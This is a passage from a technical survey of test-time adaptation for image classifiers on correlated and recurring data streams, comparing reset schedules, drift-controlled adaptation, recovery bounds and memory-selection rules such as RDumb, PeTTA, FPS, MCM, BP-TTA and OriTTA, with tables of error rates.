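Resets lose little accuracy because ETA adapts quickly. Its accuracy peaked after about 200 steps and then fell more slowly than it had risen. Averaged over abrupt ImageNet-C, the three difficulty levels of CCC, and a benchmark similar to ImageNet-C but with three-dimensional effects, RDumb had an error of 62.1%, compared with 64.5% for EATA and 79.5% for the source model. With a vision transformer on medium CCC, EATA did worse than the source model (61.5% against 58.0%), while RDumb lowered the error to 49.8%.

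Resetting a model can't prevent adaptation from doing harm between resets. On the hardest version of CCC, one of the nine networks that Press and colleagues tested had an error of 92.0% with RDumb, compared with 90.7% without adaptation.

*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* also objects to resetting at fixed intervals because accuracy drops sharply after every reset and one interval is unlikely to suit every stream. *RDUMB++* instead resets the model when changes in the entropy or distribution of its predictions suggest drift. On a correlated stream, a switch from a run of cars to a run of lorries also changes the predictions, so the detector could mistake a change of class for a change in conditions such as the weather.

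The evidence for RDumb on correlated streams comes from Hoang and colleagues and is hard to interpret. They measured an average error of 31.9% over 20 visits to CIFAR10-C, compared with 43.5% for the source model and 31.1% for LAME. But Yuan and colleagues found an error of 75.2% with test-batch statistics on a similar stream, so Hoang and colleagues probably tested a version of RDumb with safer normalisation. They also describe resets after every 1,000 images, not every 1,000 batches, which would return the network to its source weights long before it reached its best accuracy.

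### PeTTA: measuring the distance from the source model

Persistent test-time adaptation (PeTTA) keeps RoTTA's memory and robust batch normalization, but changes how strongly the network adapts. Hoang and colleagues reasoned that a system without labels can measure how far its features have moved, even though it can't measure its error.

Before deployment, PeTTA stores the mean and variance of each feature for every class in the source data. During use, it keeps a running average of the features for each predicted class. The divergence of class y is

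γ(y) = 1 − exp(−Σⱼ (current meanⱼ − source meanⱼ)² / source varianceⱼ)

with a sum over all features j. If the sum is 0.1, γ is 0.10. A sum of 0.7 gives 0.50 and a sum of 3 gives 0.95. PeTTA averages γ over the classes it predicts in the current batch and uses the result to set two controls:

penalty strength = γ · λ₀

teacher's step = (1 − γ) · α₀

The penalty holds the student's weights near those of the source model. With the CIFAR settings, λ₀ = 10 and α₀ = 0.001, a divergence of 0.50 gives a penalty strength of 5 and a teacher step size of 0.0005. At a divergence of 0.95, the penalty strength rises to 9.5 and the step size falls to 0.00005, so the teacher almost stops changing. PeTTA also adds an anchor loss, the cross-entropy between the source model's predictions and the student's.

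The table gives errors (%) on the correlated, recurring streams. ROID is the method that combines weight averaging with a correction for class frequency.

| Method | CIFAR10-C, visit 1 | Visit 10 | Visit 20 | ImageNet-C, visit 1 | Visit 10 | Visit 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 43.5 | 43.5 | 43.5 | 82.0 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| RoTTA | 24.6 | 54.1 | 70.3 | 68.3 | 96.6 | 99.6 |
| RDumb | 31.1 | 32.1 | 32.4 | 72.2 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
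| ROID | 72.7 | 72.8 | 72.7 | 62.7 | 62.6 | 62.5 |
| TRIBE | 15.3 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 63.6 | 79.8 | 99.9 |
| PeTTA | 24.3 | 22.8 | 23.0 | 65.3 | 60.0 | 60.2 |

RoTTA became worse than the source model on the seventh visit in both tests. On CIFAR10-C, it had by then processed as many images as there are frames in about 25 hours of video at ten frames a second. TRIBE became worse than the source model on the 11th visit to ImageNet-C, but it outperformed PeTTA on CIFAR10-C for all 20 visits. Hoang and colleagues report that TRIBE's risk of collapse on CIFAR10-C became clear when they extended the test to 40 visits.

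Much of PeTTA's stability on CIFAR10-C comes from the anchor loss. The average error over 20 visits was 42.6% without the anchor and the penalty, 25.4% with the anchor alone, and 22.8% with the full method. On CIFAR100-C, the corresponding errors were 63.0%, 56.5% and 35.1%, so the adjustments mattered far more there. A penalty of fixed strength hardly helped on either dataset, which supports varying its strength.

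PeTTA's lead over RDumb is less certain. Hoang and colleagues measured errors of 64% for PeTTA and 75% for RDumb on CCC, where the source model's error was 83%. In Press and colleagues' own tests on medium CCC, where the source model had nearly the same error, RDumb's error was 61.1%. The runs weren't identical, but the difference between the two RDumb results suggests that RDumb's settings account for some or all of PeTTA's lead.

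Besides the trained network, PeTTA also needs stored feature means from a small set of unlabelled source images. Features can diverge from these means because the weights are damaged, but fog can also move them when the weights are undamaged. PeTTA would then restrain adaptation just when the network needs it. Hoang and colleagues assume that successful adaptation brings the features back towards their source means, and they don't claim to have eliminated error accumulation. Tseng and colleagues later gave PeTTA a memory divided into clusters.

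### ReservoirTTA: keeping several models

A reset removes useful adaptation along with the damage. If fog returns every morning, RDumb has to adapt to it again each time. *ReservoirTTA* (Vray, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps a collection of models, each specialised in one kind of condition.

For each new sample, ReservoirTTA computes style features, which describe properties such as colour and texture more than the objects in the picture. It clusters these features as the stream arrives and sends each sample to the model for its cluster, creating a new model when the style is unfamiliar. The model for fog can therefore keep what it has learned while sunny images arrive.

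*Test-time Adaptation in the Dynamic World with Compound Domain Knowledge Management* (2022) describes a precursor to this idea. Its method copies only the BN layers for each condition and chooses a copy by comparing style features. Copying only these layers saves storage because they hold a small fraction of a network's weights.

Vray and colleagues also argue against adapting one model indefinitely, since the variance of its parameters grows linearly with time. If every update adds independent noise with variance s², the total variance after 10,000 updates is 10,000 · s². If each update also removes 1% of the distance from the source weights, the variance levels off at about 50 · s². Averaging the model's weights with the source weights has this effect, as does penalising changes to important weights.

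*When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) tests ReservoirTTA, added to another method, over 20 visits to ImageNet-C. ReservoirTTA's error fell from 68.5% on the first visit to 63.4% on the second, then stayed between 62.4% and 63.2%. RoTTA's error fell from 87.6% to 78.1% by the seventh visit but rose back to 87.0% by the 20th. The source model's error was 96.9%.

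These results show that ReservoirTTA can remain stable, but they don't show that stability requires several models. RMT, a teacher–student method with one adapting network, ended the same test with 57.9% error, or 60.2% in a version without source data.

Vray and colleagues use three schedules, which they call continual structural change, continual dynamic change and CCC. The names refer to changes in conditions, and CCC has no runs of a single class. Correlation could disrupt the clustering because a long run of similar scenes also has a recognisable style, so a street full of red buses might receive its own model. Gradual drift is a different problem because thickening fog has no obvious point at which a new model should take over.

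### How long recovery takes

The experiments above measure error over a whole stream. *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead studies how many updates a network needs after conditions change, and how correlation affects that number.

The analysis first approximates gradual drift with steps. The approximation keeps the initial distribution of images and labels until the real distribution is more than Δ/2 away, then switches to the real distribution at that moment and repeats the process from there. Distance here means the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance samples must move to turn one distribution into the other. If the real distribution moves a total distance V, the approximation needs at most about 2V/Δ steps. With V = 10, that is 20 steps for Δ = 1 and 200 for Δ = 0.1.

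The analysis measures correlation with a mixing coefficient φ(i), the most that knowing the past can change the probability of an event i steps later, under the assumption that φ(i) decays geometrically, φ(i) ≤ rⁱ. With r = 0.25, knowing the past can change a probability by at most 0.25 after one step and 0.0625 after two.

Correlated samples partly repeat one another, so their average gradient is noisier than that of independent samples. Adding up the largest possible covariances between all pairs in a batch of B samples gives

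effective batch size = B / C, with C = 1 + 4√r / (1 − √r)

| r | C | Effective size of a batch of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 64 |
| 0.01 | 1.4 | 44 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 12.8 |
| 0.5 | 10.7 | 6.0 |
| 0.9 | 75 | 0.85 |

The last row can't be literally true, because the average of a batch is never noisier than a single sample. The formula gives a worst case, and it becomes useless for long runs. In a stream of ten equally common classes with runs averaging ten images, r is about 0.89 and the effective size is already below 1.

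Recovery complexity, τ(ε, δ), is the number of updates after which the probability that the network's excess loss exceeds ε is at most δ at every step. Excess loss is the network's true loss minus the true loss at the weights that minimise the unlabelled loss near the source model. Those weights can have a high true loss, so a network can recover completely by this measure and still make many errors.

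The bounds depend on how well the unlabelled loss ψ, such as entropy, agrees with the true loss ℓ. Zhou and colleagues assume that their gradients satisfy

∇ψ · ∇ℓ ≥ a · ‖∇ℓ‖² − ζ

where a > 0 is the strength of the agreement and ζ allows for a limited amount of disagreement. Apart from constant factors, no method that learns from such gradients can recover faster than

C / (B · a · (√(ζ + 2aε) + √ζ)²)

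and a simple method with one gradient step per batch recovers within

C / (B · a² · ε) · log((Δ + ε) / ε)

If ζ is zero, the two bounds differ only by constants and the logarithm. Halving the target ε then doubles the minimum recovery time, halving the agreement a quadruples it, and correlation with r = 0.25 multiplies it by five. The lower bound shrinks as ζ grows, which makes it weaker but doesn't mean that a worse loss speeds recovery. The upper bound holds only if ζ is small compared with ε · δ, so a strict target requires an almost unbiased loss.

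The trade-off between speed and final error comes from the learning rate. A higher rate removes more of the excess at each update but also passes on more gradient noise. If one rate removes 10% of the remaining excess per update, it halves the excess in about 7 updates. A rate ten times lower needs 69 updates, but the noise's contribution to the final error is a tenth as large. With C = 5, keeping that contribution unchanged requires a rate five times lower, so recovery takes five times as long.

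Over a stream of T updates with K changes, the share of updates with too high a loss is at most

δ + (K + 1) · τ / T

A PTTA stream from CIFAR10-C has 15 conditions and about 2,344 updates. If recovery took 20 updates and δ were 5%, the loss could be too high for about 18% of the stream.

This last guarantee suits gradual drift much better than abrupt switches. It requires Δ to be at least twice the largest change between consecutive batches, and the target ε to exceed a constant multiple of Δ. So for an abrupt switch, the smallest permitted ε is as large as the bound Zhou and colleagues derive for the harm one switch can do.

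In a simulation with one adjustable weight, recovery time followed the predicted pattern. Raising a from 0.05 to 0.5 shortened recovery from 322 updates to 4, and raising the batch size B from 1 to 64 shortened it from about 324 to 6. The samples were independent, so the simulation confirms the roles of a and B but not the formula for correlation.

### Collapse and batch normalisation outside the theory

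Zhou and colleagues checked the assumption about the gradients by computing both on labelled test data. They ordered ImageNet-C with the Dirichlet method and compared Tent with the source model:

| Order of the images | Change in accuracy with Tent (points) | Corruptions improved | Agreement of the gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | +14.66 | 15 of 15 | +0.171 |
| Concentration 0.1 | +13.65 | 15 of 15 | +0.157 |
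| Concentration 0.01 | +3.61 | 12 of 15 | +0.090 |
| Concentration 0.001 | −12.65 | None | −0.028 |

When correlation was strongest, lowering the entropy raised the true loss. This violated the theory's main assumption, so its bounds don't apply to such a stream. An operator can't check the assumption during use, because computing the true gradient requires labels.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the sign of the agreement separates success from collapse. This holds for the averages in the table, although Tent did not improve results on three corruptions at a concentration of 0.01. Stronger agreement didn't predict larger gains across datasets. On shuffled CIFAR100-C the agreement was 0.705 and Tent gained 14.1 points, while on CIFAR10-C the agreement was 0.066 and Tent gained 23.0.

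The theory excludes collapse in a second way, by assuming that the weights stay within a fixed distance of the source model and that the unlabelled loss has a single minimum in that region. The proofs don't show that an adapting network's weights stay there. RDumb's resets and PeTTA's penalty can be seen as attempts to keep them there.

Correlation also violates the upper bound's assumption that each batch's gradient equals the overall gradient on average, regardless of earlier batches. If the last batch showed only cars, the next one probably will too, and its gradient will favour "car". The effective batch size doesn't account for this bias because it describes only noise.

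Batch normalisation causes the most serious mismatch. The theory defines the loss for each image separately, but with test-batch statistics an image's prediction depends on the other images in the batch. The effective size of 12.8 may understate the handicap. About 8 mixed images were enough in Schneider and colleagues' test on ImageNet-C, but when Gong and colleagues sorted that benchmark by class, replacing the statistics without any training did worse than the source model, even with batches of 64. The statistics could also explain part of Tent's 12.65-point loss, but Zhou and colleagues report no run that replaces them without training, which would isolate their effect.

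RoTTA fits the theory better in this respect, because its normalisation doesn't depend on the current batch. It still collapsed on the recurring streams, so stable normalisation didn't keep the network close to the source model.

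## From 2024: which samples the memory should keep

The balanced memories in NOTE and RoTTA limit the number of images per class but don't check whether those images differ. If a car stays in view for five seconds, a camera recording ten frames a second takes 50 nearly identical pictures of it. With ten classes and 64 slots, RoTTA keeps up to seven images labelled "car". All seven may show this one car, because CSTU tends to keep recent images with confident predictions.

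Such copies waste slots and distort the normalisation statistics. Suppose a channel averages 3 over all cars, with a standard deviation of 1 between cars. The mean over seven different cars is typically off by 0.38, but the mean over seven copies of one car is typically off by 1, the same as for a single picture. This problem does not appear in the corruption benchmarks, because each photograph occurs only once per corruption.

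### The diversity-aware buffer

Döbler, Marencke and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity-Aware Buffer for Coping with Temporally Correlated Data Streams*, filter the images before they reach the memory. Their method, DAB, keeps a running average ȳ of the network's predicted probabilities, which moves 10% of the way towards the mean prediction of each new batch. An image with the prediction ŷ gets the diversity weight

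w = 1 − (ŷ · ȳ) / (‖ŷ‖ · ‖ȳ‖)

The weight is one minus the cosine of the angle between a sample's predicted probabilities and ȳ. After a run of cars, ȳ might be 0.8 for car, 0.1 for lorry and 0.1 for bus. Another car with probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, in the same order, has a weight of 0.005, while a lorry with 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05 has a weight of 0.76.

For each batch of N images, DAB works as follows:

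1. It stores only the images whose weight is above the batch's average.
2. If the buffer is full, each new image replaces the oldest image of the largest class.
3. Once N/4 images from different classes have been replaced, DAB draws a random batch from the buffer and makes one training step.
4. After the step, every weight moves 1% of the way back to its source value.

The training step lowers a weighted entropy. Each image's entropy H is multiplied by

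(H_max / H) · exp(d)

where H_max is the largest possible entropy, DAB limits the first factor to between 1 and 10, and d is a diversity weight rescaled to between 0 and 1. The prediction of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 from the first section gets a first factor of 1.3, and one with an entropy of 0.27 gets 4.1. Since exp(d) is at most 2.7, certainty can change an image's influence far more than diversity can.

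The filter has two weaknesses. It compares a new image with the average prediction rather than with the stored images, so several frames of the same lorry can all pass before the average moves. In a batch of only cars, some images still have above-average weights, and these are the ones whose predictions look least like "car", including the network's mistakes.

Döbler and colleagues avoided unreliable BN statistics by using a vision transformer. The table gives the transformer's error rates (%) on four sets of images sorted by class. ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions of ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-D109 contains 109 classes from DomainNet.

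| Method | Stored images | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-D109 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | – | 60.2 | 53.6 | 56.0 | 70.6 |
| SAR | – | 53.9 | 58.7 | 49.9 | 74.6 |
| RoTTA | 64 | 65.1 | 53.8 | 55.8 | 70.1 |
| NOTE | 64 | 89.4 | 54.1 | 53.4 | 66.7 |
| NOTE | 4,096 | 62.9 | 50.7 | 52.6 | 64.2 |
| DAB | 64 | 69.1 | 57.0 | 56.0 | 74.4 |
| DAB | 256 | 62.1 | 50.5 | 53.5 | 69.5 |
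| DAB | 4,096 | 49.6 | 49.1 | 50.6 | 63.7 |

With a memory of 4,096 images, DAB beats the source model on all four sets, which no other method in Döbler and colleagues' tests did. With 64 images, it doesn't beat the source model on any of them, and NOTE's simpler memory does better than DAB on three. Memory size therefore matters more here than the filter. DAB also changes the memory, the loss and the weights at once, so these results can't show how much the choice of images contributes.

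### GOTTA: testing the memory rule separately

*GoTTA be Diverse* (Alhuwaider, Alsaedy and colleagues, 2026) separated the two questions by combining seven memory rules with ten adaptation methods. Under every rule, the memory stores each image with its predicted class, entropy, class probabilities and age.

- First-in-first-out (FIFO) keeps the most recent images.
- Reservoir sampling keeps a random sample of the whole stream.
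- PBRS and CSTU are the class-balanced rules of NOTE and RoTTA.
- Farthest-point sampling (FPS) looks for the stored image of the same predicted class whose probabilities are closest to those of the new image. If the class is full, that neighbour leaves, provided that its CSTU eviction score is at least as high as the new image's. The new image must also lie more than 0.005 from its nearest neighbour, measured as the straight-line distance between the two lists of probabilities.
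- FPSD is FPS with a periodic refresh, in which the current network predicts all stored images again.
- Cosine diversity sampling (CDS) fills the free slots of a class without any test. Once the class is full, CDS compares the new image with a random subset of the stored ones and discards it if any cosine similarity reaches 0.995. Otherwise it compares all the images of the class, including the new one, and removes the one most similar to another.

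A memory with eight slots and two classes shows how these rules conflict. The stream has just passed from sun into fog, and the camera is following car D.

| Stored image | Weather | Age | Probability of its class | Eviction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car A | Sun | 40 | 0.99 | 1.07 |
| Car B | Sun | 30 | 0.98 | 1.12 |
| Car C | Fog | 3 | 0.70 | 1.47 |
| Car D | Fog | 1 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Four lorries | Sun | 50 to 60 | 0.97 | not needed |

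Now another frame of car D arrives, with a probability of 0.93 for "car" and an eviction score of 0.87.

| Rule | What happens | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| FIFO | The oldest lorry leaves | After three more frames of car D, no lorries remain |
| PBRS | The frame enters with probability 4/n, where n is the number of cars seen so far | After 40 cars, the chance is 10%, so fog enters slowly |
| CSTU | Car C leaves | The only foggy images left are two frames of car D |
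| FPS | The older frame of car D leaves | Both foggy cars stay |
| CDS | The frame is discarded if the random subset contains car A, B or D | The memory keeps its variety but may miss new conditions |

FIFO makes the memory fresher but less balanced. CSTU keeps the balance but loses variety, because car C is the least certain image. FPS does best here. All its lorries still show sunny weather, but no rule could have stored a foggy lorry because none has appeared yet.

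### Results with 32 slots

Alhuwaider and colleagues ran the PTTA stream from CIFAR10-C without resets. The table shows errors (%) for the three methods that worked best with a memory, each using 32 slots. Norm replaces only the BN statistics. The source model's error is 43.5%.

| Memory rule | Norm | RoTTA | NOTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIFO | 27.4 | 31.2 | 29.0 |
| Reservoir | 49.5 | 59.7 | 45.8 |
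| PBRS | 27.5 | 30.3 | 29.7 |
| CSTU | 28.5 | 30.8 | 27.3 |
| CDS | 29.7 | 33.5 | 39.5 |
| FPSD | 30.2 | 33.7 | 34.8 |
| FPS | 23.9 | 26.1 | 30.7 |

FPS gives the lowest error with Norm and RoTTA, but CSTU gives the lowest with NOTE. CDS is worse than both class-balanced rules in all three columns, so a diversity test doesn't necessarily reduce error. Reservoir sampling does poorly because much of its memory holds samples with earlier corruptions.

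For the other seven methods, including Tent, CoTTA, SAR and EATA, no memory rule brought the error below 76%. These methods probably still normalise test images with the current batch.

Alhuwaider and colleagues report that Norm has an error of 23.9% with a FIFO memory and 75.3% without one. This gap is puzzling because, with 64 slots and batches of 64 images, the memory contains exactly the current batch, so Norm should receive the same images either way. The two versions probably apply the statistics differently, for example through a running average. Comparing memory rules with each other is therefore more informative than comparing them with no memory.

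### Memory size and type of stream

The advantage of FPS depends on the number of slots. The table gives RoTTA's errors (%) on the same stream. Without a memory, RoTTA's error was 49.9%.

| Memory rule | 8 slots | 16 slots | 32 slots | 64 slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reservoir | 82.5 | 72.0 | 59.7 | 42.3 |
| PBRS | 62.3 | 43.7 | 30.3 | 24.3 |
| CSTU | 67.4 | 45.8 | 30.8 | 24.8 |
| CDS | 68.8 | 46.9 | 33.5 | 33.6 |
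| FPSD | 60.7 | 40.2 | 33.7 | 28.3 |
| FPS | 65.2 | 44.4 | 26.1 | 24.5 |

With 8 slots, every rule made RoTTA worse than no memory. FPSD was best with 8 and 16 slots and FPS was best with 32, but PBRS caught up at 64. Alhuwaider and colleagues conclude that diversity helps most when memory is scarce. Their results at 32 slots fit this conclusion better than those at 8, where PBRS beats FPS by 3 points with RoTTA and by 10 with Norm. They fixed one random seed for each stream setting, so small differences may not be reliable.

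On ImageNet-C, Alhuwaider and colleagues reset the network before each corruption and used 64 slots. Reservoir sampling was now the best rule for Norm, though by only 0.1 points, which makes sense when old images show the same corruption as new ones. CDS and CSTU both had an error of 61.35% with RoTTA, and FPS had 62.2%. Alhuwaider and colleagues credit CDS with the best result, but 64 slots for 1,000 classes leave little room for diversity within a class. On a vision transformer, all five rules they tested with RoTTA were within 0.4 points of one another.

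Near-duplicates should matter most in video. In a stream of 1,024 short clips with added Gaussian noise, RoTTA's error was 65.9% with FPS, 75.8% with CSTU and over 99% with PBRS. This is the clearest lead for FPS, but the test covered only one kind of noise, and FPS did worse than PBRS when used with NOTE, with an error of 99.9% compared with 81.9%.

### What class probabilities miss

Alhuwaider and colleagues compare images by the network's class probabilities, although they describe their rules as promoting diversity in feature space. Two different cars, one red in sunlight and one grey in fog, may both get a probability above 0.999. FPS then treats them as duplicates and can reject the second. But two consecutive frames of one car with probabilities of 0.70 and 0.69 lie 0.014 apart, which is enough for FPS to count them as different. The test therefore mostly limits how many images with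 very confident predictions each class can contain.

Alhuwaider and colleagues also tested the rules on a two-class stream in which they copied every image four times. FPS and CDS stored fewer near-duplicates than the older rules. Exact copies are an easy case because an unchanged network gives them identical probabilities. Real video frames differ slightly, and a network that keeps adapting may give different predictions even for identical frames.

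The threshold of 0.005 also has a different effect in each rule. Suppose the memory contains an image with a probability of 1 for "car", and the model divides a new image's probability between "car" and one other class. FPS accepts the new image if its probability of "car" is below 0.996, but CDS accepts it only if that probability is below about 0.91. CDS therefore rejects many confident, correctly labelled images, which may explain some of its higher errors.

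### Multi-cluster memory: separating conditions by pixel statistics

Tseng and colleagues measure variety in the picture itself. Their multi-cluster memory (MCM) describes each image by the mean and variance of its red, green and blue values, six numbers in total. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a clear picture might have a mean of 0.45 and a variance of 0.06 in every colour, and a foggy one a mean of 0.65 and a variance of 0.02. The distance between the two descriptions is

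√(3 · (0.20² + 0.04²)) = 0.35

MCM starts a new cluster when an image lies more than 0.3 from every existing cluster's centre, as this one does. It then manages the memory as follows:

1. Each cluster holds up to 64 images. When it is full, the image with the highest score leaves, where the score adds distance from the cluster's centre to the age and entropy terms of CSTU.
2. At five clusters, MCM merges the two most similar among those created one after the other, and keeps the 64 images with the lowest entropy.
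3. For each update, MCM draws an equal number of images from every cluster.

A long drive through fog can therefore fill one cluster but not the whole store. In the eight-slot example, the new frame of car D could replace only another foggy picture, so it couldn't displace a lorry. But if all the foggy pictures show cars and the training images come equally from fog and sun, cars will outnumber lorries. The published replacement rule has no class quota to prevent this. With five clusters, equal sampling also limits the current weather to a fifth of the training images.

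Within a cluster, MCM removes unusual images, whereas FPS is meant to keep them. MCM's clusters also don't correspond exactly to weather conditions. Tseng and colleagues found several groups of pixel statistics within a single corruption, so a cluster may just be a group of dark images.

The table gives the errors (%) of RoTTA, PeTTA and ResiTTA before and after adding MCM. ResiTTA is a 2025 method designed to keep batch normalisation reliable.

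| Host method | CIFAR10-C | CIFAR100-C | ImageNet-C | DomainNet | Average reduction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoTTA | 25.2 → 22.6 | 35.0 → 33.8 | 68.3 → 67.5 | 44.3 → 42.5 | 1.6 |
| PeTTA | 24.3 → 21.6 | 35.8 → 33.0 | 65.3 → 60.3 | 43.8 → 42.8 | 2.9 |
| ResiTTA | 22.8 → 20.7 | 32.5 → 31.9 | 69.4 → 66.7 | 54.8 → 42.6 | 4.4 |

MCM lowered the error in all 12 combinations, by 2.96 points on average. For ResiTTA on DomainNet, the error fell by 12.1 points; the average drop over the other 11 is 2.1 points. Tseng and colleagues had to run the ResiTTA baseline on DomainNet themselves, and its error was over ten points higher than that of either of the other two hosts.

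The gains of 2.1 to 2.8 points on CIFAR10-C must come from some part of the method other than the use of multiple clusters. The formula for the maximum number of clusters divides the number of classes by 20, which leaves a ten-class dataset with just one.

The evidence for clusters is better on CIFAR100-C. MCM stores up to 320 images, five times the usual number, but enlarging an ordinary memory to that size hardly reduced the error of RoTTA or ResiTTA and made them up to five times slower. PeTTA ran out of GPU memory with more than 192 images in a single pool. Clusters alone lowered PeTTA's error from 35.8% to 35.3%, and adding the merging rule and equal sampling lowered it to 33.0%. The advantage lasted when the 15 corruptions were repeated 20 times, where PeTTA averaged 32.6% error with MCM and 35.1% without it.

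The error rose sharply, to 43.3%, when Tseng and colleagues clustered the network's own features instead of pixel statistics. They explain that a classifier learns to ignore lighting and noise, so its features group images by class rather than by condition. Pixel statistics can also miss some changes, since a different viewpoint or shape may barely affect them.

The threshold matters more than Tseng and colleagues suggest when they call MCM robust to it. With MCM, PeTTA's error was 35.3% at a threshold of 0.1, 35.6% at 0.5 and 36.9% at 0.7. Most of the gain over PeTTA's ordinary memory disappears at 0.1 and 0.5, and at 0.7 MCM is worse than that memory.

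### BP-TTA: a balanced batch built around current images

A store of past images always lags behind the weather. BP-TTA, from Huang and colleagues, therefore starts with the current batch and uses its memory only to fill the gaps. With ten classes and batches of 64, each class gets about six places:

- If the batch has more than six images of a class, BP-TTA keeps the six most confident.
- If it has fewer, the most confident stored images fill the remaining places.
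- If the memory doesn't have enough either, BP-TTA repeats the most confident image available.

Suppose a batch contains 50 cars, 10 lorries and 4 pedestrians. BP-TTA trains on six images from each of the ten classes, so it takes six cars, six lorries and all four pedestrians from the batch. It takes two more pedestrians and six images of each of the seven missing classes from the memory. Only 16 of the 60 training images are therefore current, and if the batch contained only cars, just six would be. The more correlated the stream is, the closer BP-TTA comes to training on the memory alone.

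A student learns to match a teacher's predictions on this batch. BP-TTA also keeps a prototype for each class, a typical feature vector that starts as the classifier's weights for that class. A second loss pulls each image's features towards the prototype of its predicted class. On CIFAR10-C, each confidently classified image replaces 70% of the old prototype, so the prototype mostly reflects the last one or two such images.

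The table gives the errors (%) that Huang and colleagues measured on PTTA streams.

| Method | CIFAR10-C | CIFAR100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 43.5 | 46.5 | 81.9 |
| RoTTA | 24.9 | 38.5 | 68.6 |
| Balanced batches alone | 25.6 | 37.8 | 67.8 |
| Prototypes alone | 50.9 | 66.0 | 68.2 |
| BP-TTA | 21.8 | 36.6 | 66.8 |

Balanced batches alone do slightly worse than RoTTA on CIFAR10-C and less than a percentage point better on the other two datasets. BP-TTA's lead there depends on adding prototypes, which increase error on both CIFAR datasets when used without balanced batches. Its CIFAR100-C result appears to come from a more strongly correlated stream than the one Yuan and colleagues used. At their Dirichlet concentration of 0.1, BP-TTA's error was 35.2%, about equal to the 35.0% they reported for RoTTA with a different order of corruptions.

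The best evidence for using current images comes from tests with faster changes. When Huang and colleagues divided each ImageNet-C corruption into eight separate stretches, RoTTA's error rose by 10.0 points to 78.6%, and BP-TTA's rose by 8.1 points to 74.9%. BP-TTA's lead grew from 1.9 to 3.7 points, but neither method performed well under frequent changes.

### One stored image per class

Hwang, Oh and colleagues (2026) reduce the memory's role the most in *The Batch Size Can Be One*. Their method, OriTTA, adapts after every image and stores one image per predicted class. It calculates a fixed target for each class from the source model's classifier before deployment, rather than deriving the targets from stored images.

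The classifier has one weight vector w(c) for each class. OriTTA subtracts the mean vector w̄, which adds the same amount to every class score and so can't affect a decision, and scales the result to length 1:

v(c) = (w(c) − w̄) / ‖w(c) − w̄‖

With two classes and weights of (3, 1) and (1, 3), the mean is (2, 2), and the directions that remain are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), before scaling. The target for class c is then

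μ(c) = ω + s · v(c)

The starting point ω is a place in feature space where the classifier gives all classes nearly equal probability. To find it without training data, OriTTA creates an artificial image for each class by changing random pixels until the source model assigns the image to that class. It places ω close to the average of these images' features and sets s to the features' median distance from ω.

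During use, OriTTA works as follows:

1. It predicts the new image, and trains on it only if its feature lies near the target of the predicted class.
2. If the entropy of the prediction is below 40% of the maximum, the image replaces the one stored for that class.
3. After every 30 images, OriTTA passes up to 20 stored images through the network and pulls their features towards their targets.
4. After every 200 images, it classifies the whole memory again. If over a quarter of the stored images receive the same label, it returns to the source weights.

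The third step protects classes that are absent from the stream, because the network keeps training on their last stored image. This image may show old weather, but its target doesn't depend on the weather. In the eight-slot example, OriTTA would store only the new frame of car D and the latest lorry.

The table gives the errors (%) when all 15 corruptions arrive in sequence. Within each corruption, the images are sorted by class and arrive one at a time. SaTeen is an entropy-based method from 2026.

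| Benchmark and network | Best other method in the test | OriTTA |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-C, WideResNet-28 | 43.1 (EATA) | 34.0 |
| CIFAR100-C, WideResNet-40 | 68.8 (SAR) | 43.0 |
| ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 with group normalisation | 78.4 (SAR) | 58.0 |
| ImageNet-C, vision transformer | 38.4 (SaTeen) | 38.0 |

Hwang and colleagues compared OriTTA with SAR, which was designed partly for shifting class frequencies, but not with any method that keeps a class-balanced memory. They left out NOTE because it requires retraining and LAME because it can't correct a single image, but they gave no reason for omitting RoTTA. Huang and colleagues tested what appears to be the same WideResNet-40 on CIFAR100-C and measured errors of 46.8% for the source model and 41.4% for RoTTA. Their stream had batches of 64 and less extreme runs, so it is unclear whether OriTTA's 43.0% error is an improvement on RoTTA.

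The collapse check is useful on its own, because a memory with one image per class stays balanced whatever images arrive. When Hwang and colleagues added this check to SAR, SAR's error on the ResNet-50 stream fell from 78.4% to 61.5%, with three resets per run. RDumb, which resets on a fixed schedule, reset 11 times and had an error of 71.4%.

### The cost of storage

An uncompressed colour image of 224 by 224 pixels takes about 150 kilobytes. RoTTA's 64 images therefore take about 10 megabytes, MCM's 320 take 48 megabytes, and one image for each of 1,000 classes takes 150 megabytes. DAB's largest buffer takes over 600 megabytes, about six times as much as the weights of a ResNet-50. Tseng and colleagues suggest storing compact representations instead, but a method that trains on the images would then need a different way to update the early layers.

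Processing stored images also takes time. On ImageNet-C, OriTTA needed about 26 milliseconds per image on a fast graphics card, compared with 6 for the unadapted network. FPSD has to recompute its predictions for every stored image at each refresh, while FIFO needs no comparisons.

### Wrong labels in the memory

Both FPS and CDS compare a new image only with stored images of the same predicted class. If the network labels one frame of a vehicle "car" and the next "lorry", neither rule detects that the two are nearly identical. MCM's clusters don't depend on labels, so a wrong label can't put an image in the wrong cluster.

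Selecting confident images reduces the number of wrong labels but doesn't eliminate them. In BP-TTA, if the only stored image of a rare class is mislabelled, that image can fill all six of the class's places. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that OriTTA can also store a confident mistake. OriTTA then pulls that image towards the wrong target until another image with the same predicted class replaces it, and the collapse check won't detect a few such errors.

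Recomputing the predicted labels of stored images could correct old mistakes, but a damaged network could also replace correct labels with wrong ones. OriTTA keeps the original labels for this reason. FPSD refreshes the labels, along with the stored probabilities and entropies. On CIFAR10-C, refreshing lowered RoTTA's error by about 4 points with 8 or 16 memory slots, but raised it by 7.6 points with 32 slots and 3.8 with 64.

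## 2022 to 2026: tests on driving data and other real video

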